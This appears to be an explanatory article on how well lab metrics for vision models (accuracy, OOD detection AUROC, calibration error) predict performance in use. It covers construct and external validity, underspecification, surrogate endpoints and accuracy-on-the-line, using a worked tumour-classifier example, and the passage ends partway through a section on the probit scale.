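# Lab reliability metrics for vision models: whether they predict performance in use, and whether they move together

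## The measurements and datasets that lab tests use

A vision model takes an image and returns a judgement about it, such as the species of an animal in a photograph, the use of a plot of land seen from a satellite, or whether a tissue sample contains a tumour. Before anyone puts such a model to use, its developers usually compute lab metrics, which are scores on a fixed set of images whose correct labels they already know. A hospital or a car maker wants to know the model's deployment performance, which is how well it will do with the images, users and equipment of its actual work. Often nobody can measure this beforehand, because the equipment may not have arrived, the correct diagnoses may take months to come in, or a trial may put patients at risk.

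Developers therefore rely on lab metrics, which raises two questions. Does a good lab score predict good performance in use? And does a good score on one metric imply good scores on the others, so that developers could measure accuracy alone?

The definitions all use one invented example. A classifier (a model that picks one label from a fixed list) looks at microscope images of lymph-node tissue and chooses between healthy tissue, tumour type A and tumour type B. Its developers trained it on slides from a single hospital. In use, three kinds of image cause trouble. Some come from a new scanner that gives the same tissue slightly different colours, and the classifier should label these as usual. Some show a tumour type C that is not on the list, and it should decline to label these and hand them to a pathologist. Others are borderline images on which experienced pathologists disagree, and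 it should have only modest confidence in its labels for these. Researchers measure these three abilities separately.

### Accuracy on familiar and on shifted images

Test accuracy is the share of held-out images that a model labels correctly. Held-out images come from the same source as the training images, but the developers don't use them for training. If the classifier labels 950 of 1,000 held-out slides from the first hospital correctly, its test accuracy is 95%. Many papers call this in-distribution accuracy.

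Shifted accuracy is accuracy on images with the same classes but changed conditions, such as a new hospital, camera or year. If the classifier gets 820 of 1,000 slides from the new scanner right, its shifted accuracy is 82%. Each shift tested gives a separate figure, and a good result on one scanner may not carry over to another scanner or country.

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep its accuracy on images that someone has altered to make it fail. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) scored more than 500 models on five properties, including this one.

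### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for both the scanner images and tumour type C, which causes a lot of confusion. In the broad sense, the term covers any difference between training and test data. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses this sense, defining test data as OOD whenever the joint distribution of images and labels differs from the one in training. In the narrow sense, it covers only images from classes that were absent from training.

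The term "out-of-distribution detection" has been ambiguous from the start. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces it to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They described the task broadly, as predicting whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data. But the unfamiliar photographs in their vision tests mostly showed things outside the classifier's categories, such as scenes given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) remark in *PLEX* that recent work has moved to the broad sense, and they call the detection of new classes "open set recognition" instead.

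Two further terms make the distinction exact. Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its label, and $P_{tr}$ and $P_{te}$ for the training and test distributions. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the images that leaves the labelling rule alone:

$$P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{te}(x), \qquad P_{tr}(y \mid x) = P_{te}(y \mid x)$$

Semantic shift occurs when the test images belong to new classes, so the training and test labels don't overlap. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent axes. A slide of tumour type C from the new scanner would have some semantic shift from the tumour type and some covariate shift from the scanner.

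The distinction matters because the two shifts call for opposite responses. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observe that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test whether a model generalises, while detection tasks mostly target semantic shift. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) requires a model to keep classifying known classes under changed conditions and to flag only new classes. A detector that flagged every slide from the new scanner would do well under the broad definition but would be useless to the hospital. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) adds that engineers choose architectures and train on altered copies of images to keep a model's predictions the same under covariate shift, so using those predictions to detect it works against the design.

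An alarm that reacts only to a change in conditions is still useful. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* gives the example of a system that starts running at night, when the objects are familiar but performance will probably fall. Detecting such a change is a different task from recognising an unknown class, and it needs its own test.

From here on, "OOD detection" means only flagging images that the model should not classify at all, such as those of an unknown class. "Shifted accuracy" means performance on known classes under changed conditions, even where the original papers use "OOD accuracy" or "OOD performance", as *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) does.

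### How a classifier produces a confidence

OOD detection and calibration both usually start from the model's confidence. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out, a neural network first computes one raw number, called a logit, for each class on its list. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

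$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The model's label is the class with the highest $p_k$, and that value is its confidence. Suppose the tumour classifier produces the logits 3, 1 and 0 for healthy tissue, type A and type B. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 23.8, so the softmax values are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The label is "healthy", with confidence 0.84.

Because softmax uses an exponential, small changes in the logits can produce large changes in confidence. If the first logit had been 5 instead of 3, the confidence would have been 0.98. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because only the differences between them count. Logits of 13, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 3, 1 and 0, so some detection methods use the largest logit itself. The probabilities must also sum to one over the listed classes, with no entry for "none of these",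 so a classifier given a slide of tumour type C still divides the whole probability among healthy tissue, type A and type B. A detector based on confidence can detect such a slide only if the classifier divides the probability more evenly than usual.

The formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with a confidence of 0.84 are right 84% of the time, so this has to be checked on data. Developers can adjust the confidence after training, for example by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number and doesn't change the predicted labels.

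### AUROC: ranking familiar above unfamiliar

An OOD detector gives each image $x$ a familiarity score $s(x)$. It accepts the image if $s(x) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold, and flags it otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the highest softmax probability as the score, and many later methods differ mainly in the score they use.

The choice of threshold is a trade-off between false alarms and misses, which makes it awkward to compare detectors at any single setting. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the choice. As Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, it equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive example (here a familiar image) scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one (an unfamiliar image). With $n_F$ familiar images scoring $s_i$, $n_U$ unfamiliar images scoring $u_j$, and ties counting one half:

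$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_F\, n_U} \sum_{i=1}^{n_F} \sum_{j=1}^{n_U} \left[ \mathbf{1}(s_i > u_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_i = u_j) \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The metric is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance.

In an example with ten slides, six show familiar tissue and have scores of 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.58. The other four show tumour type C, which is unfamiliar, and have scores of 0.90, 0.69, 0.55 and 0.42. That makes 24 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar slide. The familiar slides at 0.97 and 0.93 score higher than all four unfamiliar ones (8 pairs). Those at 0.88, 0.81 and 0.74 score higher than all but the one at 0.90 (9 pairs), and the slide at 0.58 scores higher than two (2 pairs). The familiar slide scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.79.

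The name comes from another way to calculate the same number, which is to plot the share of familiar images accepted against the share of unfamiliar images accepted at every possible threshold, then measure the area under the curve. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector accepts five of the six familiar slides and one of the four unfamiliar ones; at 0.5, it accepts all six and three of the four. The area under the full curve is again 0.79. Some papers instead report one point on the curve, commonly the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

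AUROC does not depend on how rare unfamiliar images are. Suppose the hospital keeps the threshold at 0.7 and receives 1,200 familiar slides and 12 of type C, with the same error rates as in the small sample. The detector catches nine of the 12 but also flags 200 familiar slides, so only about 4% of its alarms are genuine. The AUROC is still 0.79. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which depends on the proportion of unfamiliar images. When unfamiliar slides are the class to find, precision is the share of flagged slides that are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of unfamiliar slides that the detector flags.

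The same formula measures failure detection, the ability to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. For this use, the model's correct predictions replace the familiar images and its mistakes replace the unfamiliar ones.

### ECE: whether confidence matches accuracy

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Guo and colleagues define a perfectly calibrated model as one for which, at every confidence level $p$, the chance of a correct label is $p$: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. No finite set of images can check this at every level, so researchers group predictions with similar confidence into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over $M$ such bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

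$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

$n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin. A lower ECE is better, and a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

Suppose the tumour classifier makes ten predictions on familiar slides, and we sort them into five bins of width 0.2. The two lowest bins are empty.

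| Bin | Confidences of right answers | Confidences of wrong answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.96, 0.94, 0.87, 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 × 5/10 = 0.05 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.78, 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.033 × 3/10 = 0.01 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 × 2/10 = 0 |

The ECE is 0.06. A related measure, maximum calibration error, takes the largest gap in any bin, here 0.10.

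The same ten predictions give an ECE of 0.31 when grouped into ten bins of width 0.1 instead of five wider bins. Each bin now holds only one to three predictions, so chance errors that cancelled inside the wider bins no longer do. The tiny sample exaggerates the effect, but ECE does depend on the number of bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes a trade-off in which few bins hide errors and many bins make the estimate noisy, and notes that some researchers prefer bins with equal numbers of predictions. The definition of ECE has also varied. An early version in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) applied only to two classes and compared the predicted probability with the share of positive cases in ten bins. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that the original formulation didn't specify how to draw the bins or handle several classes. ECE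 values from two papers are comparable only if the papers used the same binning method.

ECE also doesn't measure how well a model performs its task. Pavlovic describes a model that always predicts the most common class, with that class's frequency as its confidence. If 70% of slides are healthy, a model that labels every slide "healthy" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of 0 but misses every tumour. ECE also ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. Two models can both give "healthy" 0.6, while one gives the remaining 0.4 to an aggressive tumour and the other gives it to a harmless one. ECE treats these predictions as equal, though the difference would matter to a doctor. Stricter versions of calibration check each class's probability separately or the whole list of probabilities at once.

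Two other scores often appear beside ECE. Negative log-likelihood adds up $-\log p$ over the images, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The Brier score averages the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Both scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so a change in either score could come from a change in accuracy, calibration or both.

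Lab tests also assume that each image has one correct label, which is doubtful for borderline slides. If three of five pathologists see type A and two see healthy tissue, a majority vote makes the label "type A". Against that label, a confidence of 0.6 looks no more accurate than 0.9, even though it matches the pathologists' split. Pavlovic describes keeping the votes as a distribution, here 0.6 and 0.4, and measuring the model's distance from it. A model that gave type A 0.9 and healthy tissue 0.1 would be off by 0.3, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. This method needs many opinions per image, which few datasets have.

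The ten predictions in the table also show that the definitions of accuracy, failure-detection AUROC and ECE do not force them to move together. The accuracy is 70%, and the AUROC is 0.62 because the correct prediction has the higher confidence in 13 of the 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. Replacing every confidence $c$ with $0.5 + c/2$ changes neither the labels nor the order of the confidences, so accuracy and AUROC stay the same, but the ECE, computed with five bins, triples to 0.18. If these metrics do move together across real models, the cause must be how people build and train the models, and only measurement can establish that.

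### The recurring datasets

ImageNet is the standard collection for image classification, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its validation set of 50,000 images usually serves as the test set. Several other sets reuse its classes under changed conditions:

- ImageNet-V2 is a fresh test set of 10,000 images from about a decade later. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built it by following the original collection process as closely as possible, so the intended shift is very small.
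- ImageNet-C applies artificial corruptions to the original validation images at increasing severity; *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) uses 19 of them.
- ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, such as paintings and cartoons.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings.

Smaller experiments often use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which hold 50,000 training and 10,000 test images each, in 10 and 100 classes.

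To test OOD detection, researchers commonly take the unfamiliar images from a different dataset. These images tend to differ from the familiar ones in style as well as class, so a detector may succeed by reacting to style alone. *ImageNet-OOD* is meant to prevent this by using new classes with as little covariate shift as possible.

Three datasets with shifts from real applications come from WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets that Koh and colleagues adapted from earlier collections.

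| Dataset | Images | Task | What changes between training and test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps | Name the animal species (182 classes) | The cameras | Macro F1 |
| FMoW | 523,846 satellite images from five world regions | Name the building or land use (62 classes) | The year; training images date from before 2013, test images from 2016 or later | Accuracy in the worst region |
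| Camelyon17 | 455,954 small patches of lymph-node slides from five hospitals | Tumour or no tumour | The hospital | Average accuracy |

A camera trap is a fixed camera triggered by heat or movement, and the background, angle, lighting and mix of animals change from one camera to another. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one species. Macro F1 averages F1 over all species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. The FMoW score is used for a similar reason. Africa has far fewer images than the Americas, so a plain average could hide a failure in Africa.

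Camelyon17 is the closest real counterpart to the tumour example, although it has two classes and its main source of variation is probably the staining of the slides. Its test hospital was chosen because its patches looked most different from the rest. WILDS, the benchmark that includes Camelyon17, accepted only datasets whose shift substantially lowered the performance of standard models, and left out other real shifts that did little harm. The average performance drop across WILDS is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a typical change of hospital, camera or year.

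## What a lab score must satisfy to stand in for performance in use

A score of 95% on held-out slides is a fact about those slides. Concluding that the classifier will help a hospital takes further assumptions, and any of them may be false. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow a scheme from the theory of psychological testing to make this explicit:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

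Here $M(F)$ stands for the scores measured on a set of models $F$, $A$ for the added assumptions, and $I$ for the conclusion. Researchers are advised to state the conclusion exactly, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. A single failed assumption can undermine the conclusion, so the weakest one deserves the most attention.

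Using a lab score to stand in for a vision model's performance in use depends on four main assumptions. The score has to measure the property it is named after, and the test images have to represent the images the model processes in use. The score also has to be related to the result of the whole system, including the people and equipment around the model. Finally, the relation between score and performance has to hold after developers start training models to raise the score.

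Which of these assumptions are needed depends on the claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) criticises the use of narrow benchmark results to support grand claims about AI, such as general reasoning ability. Stanford HAI's guide to that paper for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI*, therefore makes identifying the exact claim the first step. "It labels 95% of our held-out slides correctly" needs almost no assumptions. "It recognises these tumours" needs the first two, and "it gets patients a correct diagnosis sooner" also needs the assumption about the whole system.

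### Construct validity: whether the score measures the named property

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, separate the construct, which nobody can observe directly, from its operationalization, the procedure that turns it into a number. One of their examples is the models that select patients for some American health care programmes, which offer extra help to people with complex conditions. These models are meant to identify the patients with the greatest care needs, but many predict care costs instead. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access, so a model could predict costs perfectly and still select the wrong patients. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, because Black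 and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and describe several checks. Content validity concerns whether the measure covers the whole property, and discriminant validity whether it also picks up something else. For example, an OOD detection score that partly reflects image style has poor discriminant validity.

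As a measure of general visual recognition, ImageNet accuracy is weakest on content validity. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no finite dataset can measure a general ability. They cite an analysis which found that 45% of the images in the 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. They also find the choice of classes arbitrary. Freiesleben and Zezulka view ImageNet more favourably, pointing out that its creators drew the 1,000 classes at random from more than 5,000 and deliberately varied pose, size and lighting, though the creators later added 90 dog breeds to make the task harder.

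The scoring rule can also distort the measurement. The ImageNet competition counted a prediction as correct if the true label was among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a photograph of a dog on a street, labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model that guesses this breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan is counted as correct. A model that guesses two other schnauzer breeds, an Irish terrier and two objects found on a street is counted as incorrect, although its guesses make more sense for the photograph.

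Raji and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should test concrete, well-defined tasks. This suits a hospital, whose task is already concrete, but the hospital still has to define what it wants. According to Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, machine-learning researchers tend to go from a broad idea to a measuring instrument without first defining the idea. "Reliability" is a good example of such an idea. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the study by Corso and colleagues in *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*. The summary starts from an official American definition, which calls an item reliable if it performs as required under given conditions, and notes that this leaves open what is required and which conditions matter.

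### External validity: whether the test images represent those met in use

External validity is the degree to which a result found in one population or setting holds in another. Some authors, including Raji and colleagues, count construct validity as part of it, but poor construct validity calls for a better score, while poor external validity calls for better test images.

Statistical theory justifies generalizing from a lab score only to new images from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are enough for the lab error to estimate the error on such images: the test images played no part in building the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. For 950 correct labels out of 1,000, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%. With 10,000 slides and the same accuracy, it would narrow to about 94.6%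 to 95.4%, but the extra slides would give no evidence about accuracy at another hospital.

The mix of images can change even when each kind of image stays the same. Suppose an OOD detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar images and catches 80% of unfamiliar ones. Two hospitals each run it on 10,000 images, of which 1% are unfamiliar at one hospital and 20% at the other.

| | 1% unfamiliar | 20% unfamiliar |
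|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images flagged | 80 of 100 | 1,600 of 2,000 |
| Familiar images wrongly flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 400 of 8,000 |
| Flags that are right | 80 of 575 (14%) | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) |
| Unfamiliar images among those accepted | 20 of 9,425 (0.2%) | 400 of 8,000 (5%) |

The detector's lab score is the same in both cases. In general, if a share $\pi$ of images is unfamiliar, and the detector catches a share $r$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of familiar ones, the share of flags that are right is

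$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

With these error rates, half the flags are correct when about 6% of the images are unfamiliar. In a lab test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, 94% of the flags would be correct, a rate neither hospital would see.

It isn't obvious which hospital the detector serves better. At the first, staff waste most of their time on false alarms, but almost everything the detector accepts is familiar. At the second, staff can trust the flags, but 400 unfamiliar images reach a classifier that has no correct label for them. To predict either result, a hospital must estimate its own share of unfamiliar images, which the lab can't supply.

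### From the model's score to the result of the whole system

A flag or a label has no effect until somebody acts on it. If the first hospital's pathologists can review only 200 slides, they will leave most of the 575 flagged slides unread, including many of the unfamiliar ones that the detector caught. Temperature scaling can lower a model's ECE, but it leaves every label unchanged, so it helps patients only if someone uses the model's confidence to make decisions.

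A more accurate model can be less useful to the person using it. Suppose a pathologist working alone finds 90 of 100 tumours. Model A finds 92, including four of the ten that the pathologist misses. Model B finds only 85, but these include eight of the ten. If the pathologist accepts every correct addition, and both models raise the same number of false alarms, the pathologist finds 94 tumours with model A and 98 with model B. The benefit depends on whether the model misses the same tumours as the pathologist, which test accuracy doesn't measure.

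Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a sound interpretation of a score doesn't by itself justify using it for a decision. They also require the rule for acting on the score to reflect the benefits and drawbacks of each action, treat subgroups fairly, and avoid harmful side effects compared with other rules. The acceptable error rate also varies with the decision. Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who remarked that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more.

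*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the law. It rejects any universal accuracy threshold and divides the burden of proof between the provider, who supplies evidence of what the model can do and where it fails, and the deployer, who has to justify its use at the particular site, including the decision policy. It also warns against averaging results across dimensions, because a strong result on one could hide a serious weakness on another. Dividing the burden of proof this way seems sensible, since a manufacturer can measure a detector's error rates but seldom knows how many slides a given hospital can review. Even so, local estimates of this kind can't replace results from actual clinics and roads, where users may behave in ways nobody assumed.

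### Ranking and level

Suppose three models score 90%, 92% and 94% in the lab, and 70%, 73% and 75% in use. The lab scores rank the models correctly but are about 20 points too high. A developer could still use them to choose the best of the three, but they would badly mislead a hospital that requires 85% in use. The hospital needs lab scores that predict the models' level of performance, which is harder than predicting their ranking because it requires knowing the size of the drop as well as its direction.

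Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about how models rank much better than claims about how well each model performs. On ImageNet-V2, models did about 11% to 14% worse than on the original test set but ranked in the same order. In another study, 16 models ranked in almost the same order on other image-classification tasks as on ImageNet. But absolute scores can fall sharply after small changes to the images.

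Rankings are less reliable when models perform about equally well. Freiesleben and Zezulka also discuss a sociology contest in which 160 models predicted life outcomes for 15-year-olds. When the organisers repeatedly resampled the test data, the winning model for school grades changed in more than half of the resamples. The models performed so similarly that the chance selection of test cases often decided their order. More test cases would help, but models with equal scores can also differ in ways that no amount of ordinary test data will show.

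### Underspecification: equal scores, different behaviour

Underspecification means that many different models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) introduces it with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate per day and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. A rate of 0.2 fits both $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.45$ with $D = 4$, so the early data can't distinguish them. But if nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 12% in the second.

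A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers instead of two, so the training data leave far more undecided. To test whether this matters, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times and changed only arbitrary details, mainly the random seed, which sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. After confirming that the copies had nearly equal test accuracy, they compared them on stress tests, which are sets of images chosen to probe a particular ability. If the training data had led the model to learn the wrong thing, all copies should have failed in the same way. Large differences between copies would mean that the data had not determined the model's behaviour.

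They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger model, each by taking the same network, already trained on a much bigger image collection, and training it further on ImageNet. The stress tests included ImageNet-C at its highest severity and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects from 113 ImageNet classes in varied settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

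| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The means fall because models ordinarily lose accuracy under a shift. The evidence for underspecification is the spread among copies, shown in brackets. On pixelated images, the spread among ResNet-50 copies was more than 20 times as large as on the ordinary test set. A copy one standard deviation above the mean got about 22% of the pixelated images right and a copy one standard deviation below it got about 17%, though their test accuracies were practically the same. Within each group, test accuracy was only weakly correlated with accuracy on the corrupted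 images, and every 95% confidence interval for the correlation included zero.

The ObjectNet result is less striking. The spread was greater than chance would explain (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50, and lower for BiT), but it was at most half a percentage point. Test accuracy was also somewhat informative for BiT (rank correlation 0.47, interval 0.13 to 0.71). Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes. Some of that increase is expected, because models that are usually wrong can choose many different wrong labels.

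These results are compatible with the stable rankings on ImageNet. BiT had the higher test accuracy and also did better on every stress test in the table. Test accuracy ranked two very different models correctly but was little help in choosing among near-identical copies of either one.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar behaviour in two medical models designed for real use. One detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The researchers made ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUROCs varied more on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 images of the standard test set (p = 0.007). The calibration curves of two copies were nearly identical for the four familiar camera types but clearly different for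 the new one, so checking calibration on familiar cameras would not have revealed the difference.

The other model classifies skin conditions. The researchers compared ten copies of it on patients with different skin types, graded on a standard scale from light to dark. Accuracy varied between copies more than chance would suggest for type IV (798 images, p = 0.03), but not for type II (437 images, p = 0.29), type III or type V. This is weak evidence, because four independent tests would give at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

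The retina result implies that a hospital's successful trial on a new camera is evidence only for the copy of the model it tested. If the manufacturer later retrains the model, even on the same data, the new copy may have the same test accuracy but handle that camera differently, so it needs its own test. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for each behaviour that an application requires. Developers could also use a stress test to choose among equally accurate copies, but they would then be optimising for the stress test score.

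### Surrogate endpoints: whether raising the score raises performance

The strongest of the three claims is that changes which improve the lab score will also improve performance in use. This is a causal claim, so a correlation across existing models doesn't establish it. Medicine has long had the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are results that doctors can measure early, such as cholesterol, in place of the outcome that matters to the patient, such as a heart attack. Hormone replacement therapy lowers LDL cholesterol, and many doctors expected it to protect women's hearts. But in a randomised trial, women who took it had more cardiac events than women who took a placebo.

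The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal criterion in 1989. A test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it changes the true endpoint. His central condition is that, once the surrogate $S$ is known, the treatment $Z$ gives no further information about the true endpoint $T$:

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

For a vision model, $S$ is the lab score, $T$ is performance in use and $Z$ is the training strategy. The condition requires that models with equal lab scores perform equally well in use, whichever strategy produced them.

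Correlation with performance in use is not enough for a lab score to stand in for it. Baker and Kramer (2003) show this in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* with a graph of the true endpoint against the surrogate. Each treatment group can lie on its own straight line, and comparing the groups by the surrogate can still give the wrong answer. Suppose every model trained with an old strategy scores exactly 10 points lower in use than in the lab, and every model trained with a new one scores 18 points lower. The old models average 85% in the lab and 75% in use, while the new ones average 90% in the lab and 72% in use. The correlation within each group is perfect, but the new strategy raised the lab score by 5 points and lowered performance in use by 3. Baker and Kramer advise against basing conclusions on a surrogate supported only by correlation within a group, even in early trials.

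D'Amour and colleagues cite a case that shows how a training strategy could have this effect. A classifier of skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink helps predict the diagnosis, so a model that detects it better will score higher on test images from the same source. In use, though, the model is supposed to help with the diagnosis before any doctor has marked the skin. Detecting ink better would then be useless, and could do harm if the model learned less about what lesions look like as a result.

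Competition can also distort scores. Raji and colleagues mention that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet to strengthen its marketing. Even without cheating, researchers who have worked on the same test images for years may have come to favour methods that happen to suit those images. ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images, offers some reassurance about this. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that newer and more accurate models lost less accuracy on the new images, whereas adaptation to the old images should not have weakened over time. ImageNet-V2's creators therefore attributed the drop to slight differences in how the two sets were collected.

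For a surrogate to be considered good, Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, require a strong association at two levels. Among individual patients, the surrogate must be associated with the true endpoint. Across trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate must be associated with its effect on the true endpoint. When the surrogate is a lab score for a machine learning model, the counterpart of a trial is a change in training strategy, with its effect measured both in the lab and in use. Testing many models trained in the same way would provide no evidence at this level, because there would be no change in training to compare.

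The 500 models of Corso and colleagues include many such changes, but the study compared lab metrics only with each other. CSET reports that almost all of the changes improved one metric at a time, with pre-training on other data as the main exception, and infers that unmeasured real-world performance might not improve either. That is a reasonable warning, but the study didn't test it. A direct test would assign the old and new models to clinics at random and compare the results for patients. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out what such trials can and cannot support, taking most of its principles from a standard framework for validity in social science. Each trial would test only one change, so showing that gains in the lab score reliably bring gains in use would take a series of trials.

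## How test accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted images

The strongest evidence that test accuracy is informative comes from comparing large numbers of models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found that, for many shifts, accuracy on shifted images rises in a nearly straight line with test accuracy. This pattern is known as accuracy on the line. Where it holds, the model with the best test accuracy is also about the best choice for shifted images, such as those from a new scanner, and anyone who knows the line can predict how far the model's accuracy will fall.

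Older theory gives no reason to expect this. It offers bounds of the form

$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \leq d(D, D')$$

where $f$ is the model, $D$ and $D'$ are the original and shifted distributions, and $d$ is a distance between them. If the distance is 0.2, a model with 90% test accuracy could have any shifted accuracy from 70% to 100%, and a model with 85% could have anything from 65% to 100%. The bound allows the worse model to overtake the better one.

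### From rebuilt test sets to natural shifts

Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that, for both, a model's accuracy on the new set was an almost perfectly linear function of its accuracy on the original. Their new CIFAR-10 set, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the original. A standard network still lost 8 to 9 percentage points on it, although people do about equally well on both sets. Models also lost accuracy on the new ImageNet set, ImageNet-V2 (2019), but their ranking stayed largely the same.

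To check whether the linear trends were peculiar to rebuilt test sets, where the shift is small by design, Taori and colleagues (*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, 2020) tested ImageNet models on natural shifts, including ObjectNet and video frames. According to Miller and colleagues, the trends appeared there too. But all of these models started from ImageNet, and nearly all were convolutional networks, the standard design for image classifiers at the time.

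### The probit scale

The line relating test accuracy to accuracy on shifted images is straightest on a scale that stretches out differences near 100%. On the ordinary scale, accuracy can't go above 100%, so any rising line has to stop or bend. A one-point gain also halves the number of errors when it starts from 98%, but hardly changes it when it starts from 50%.

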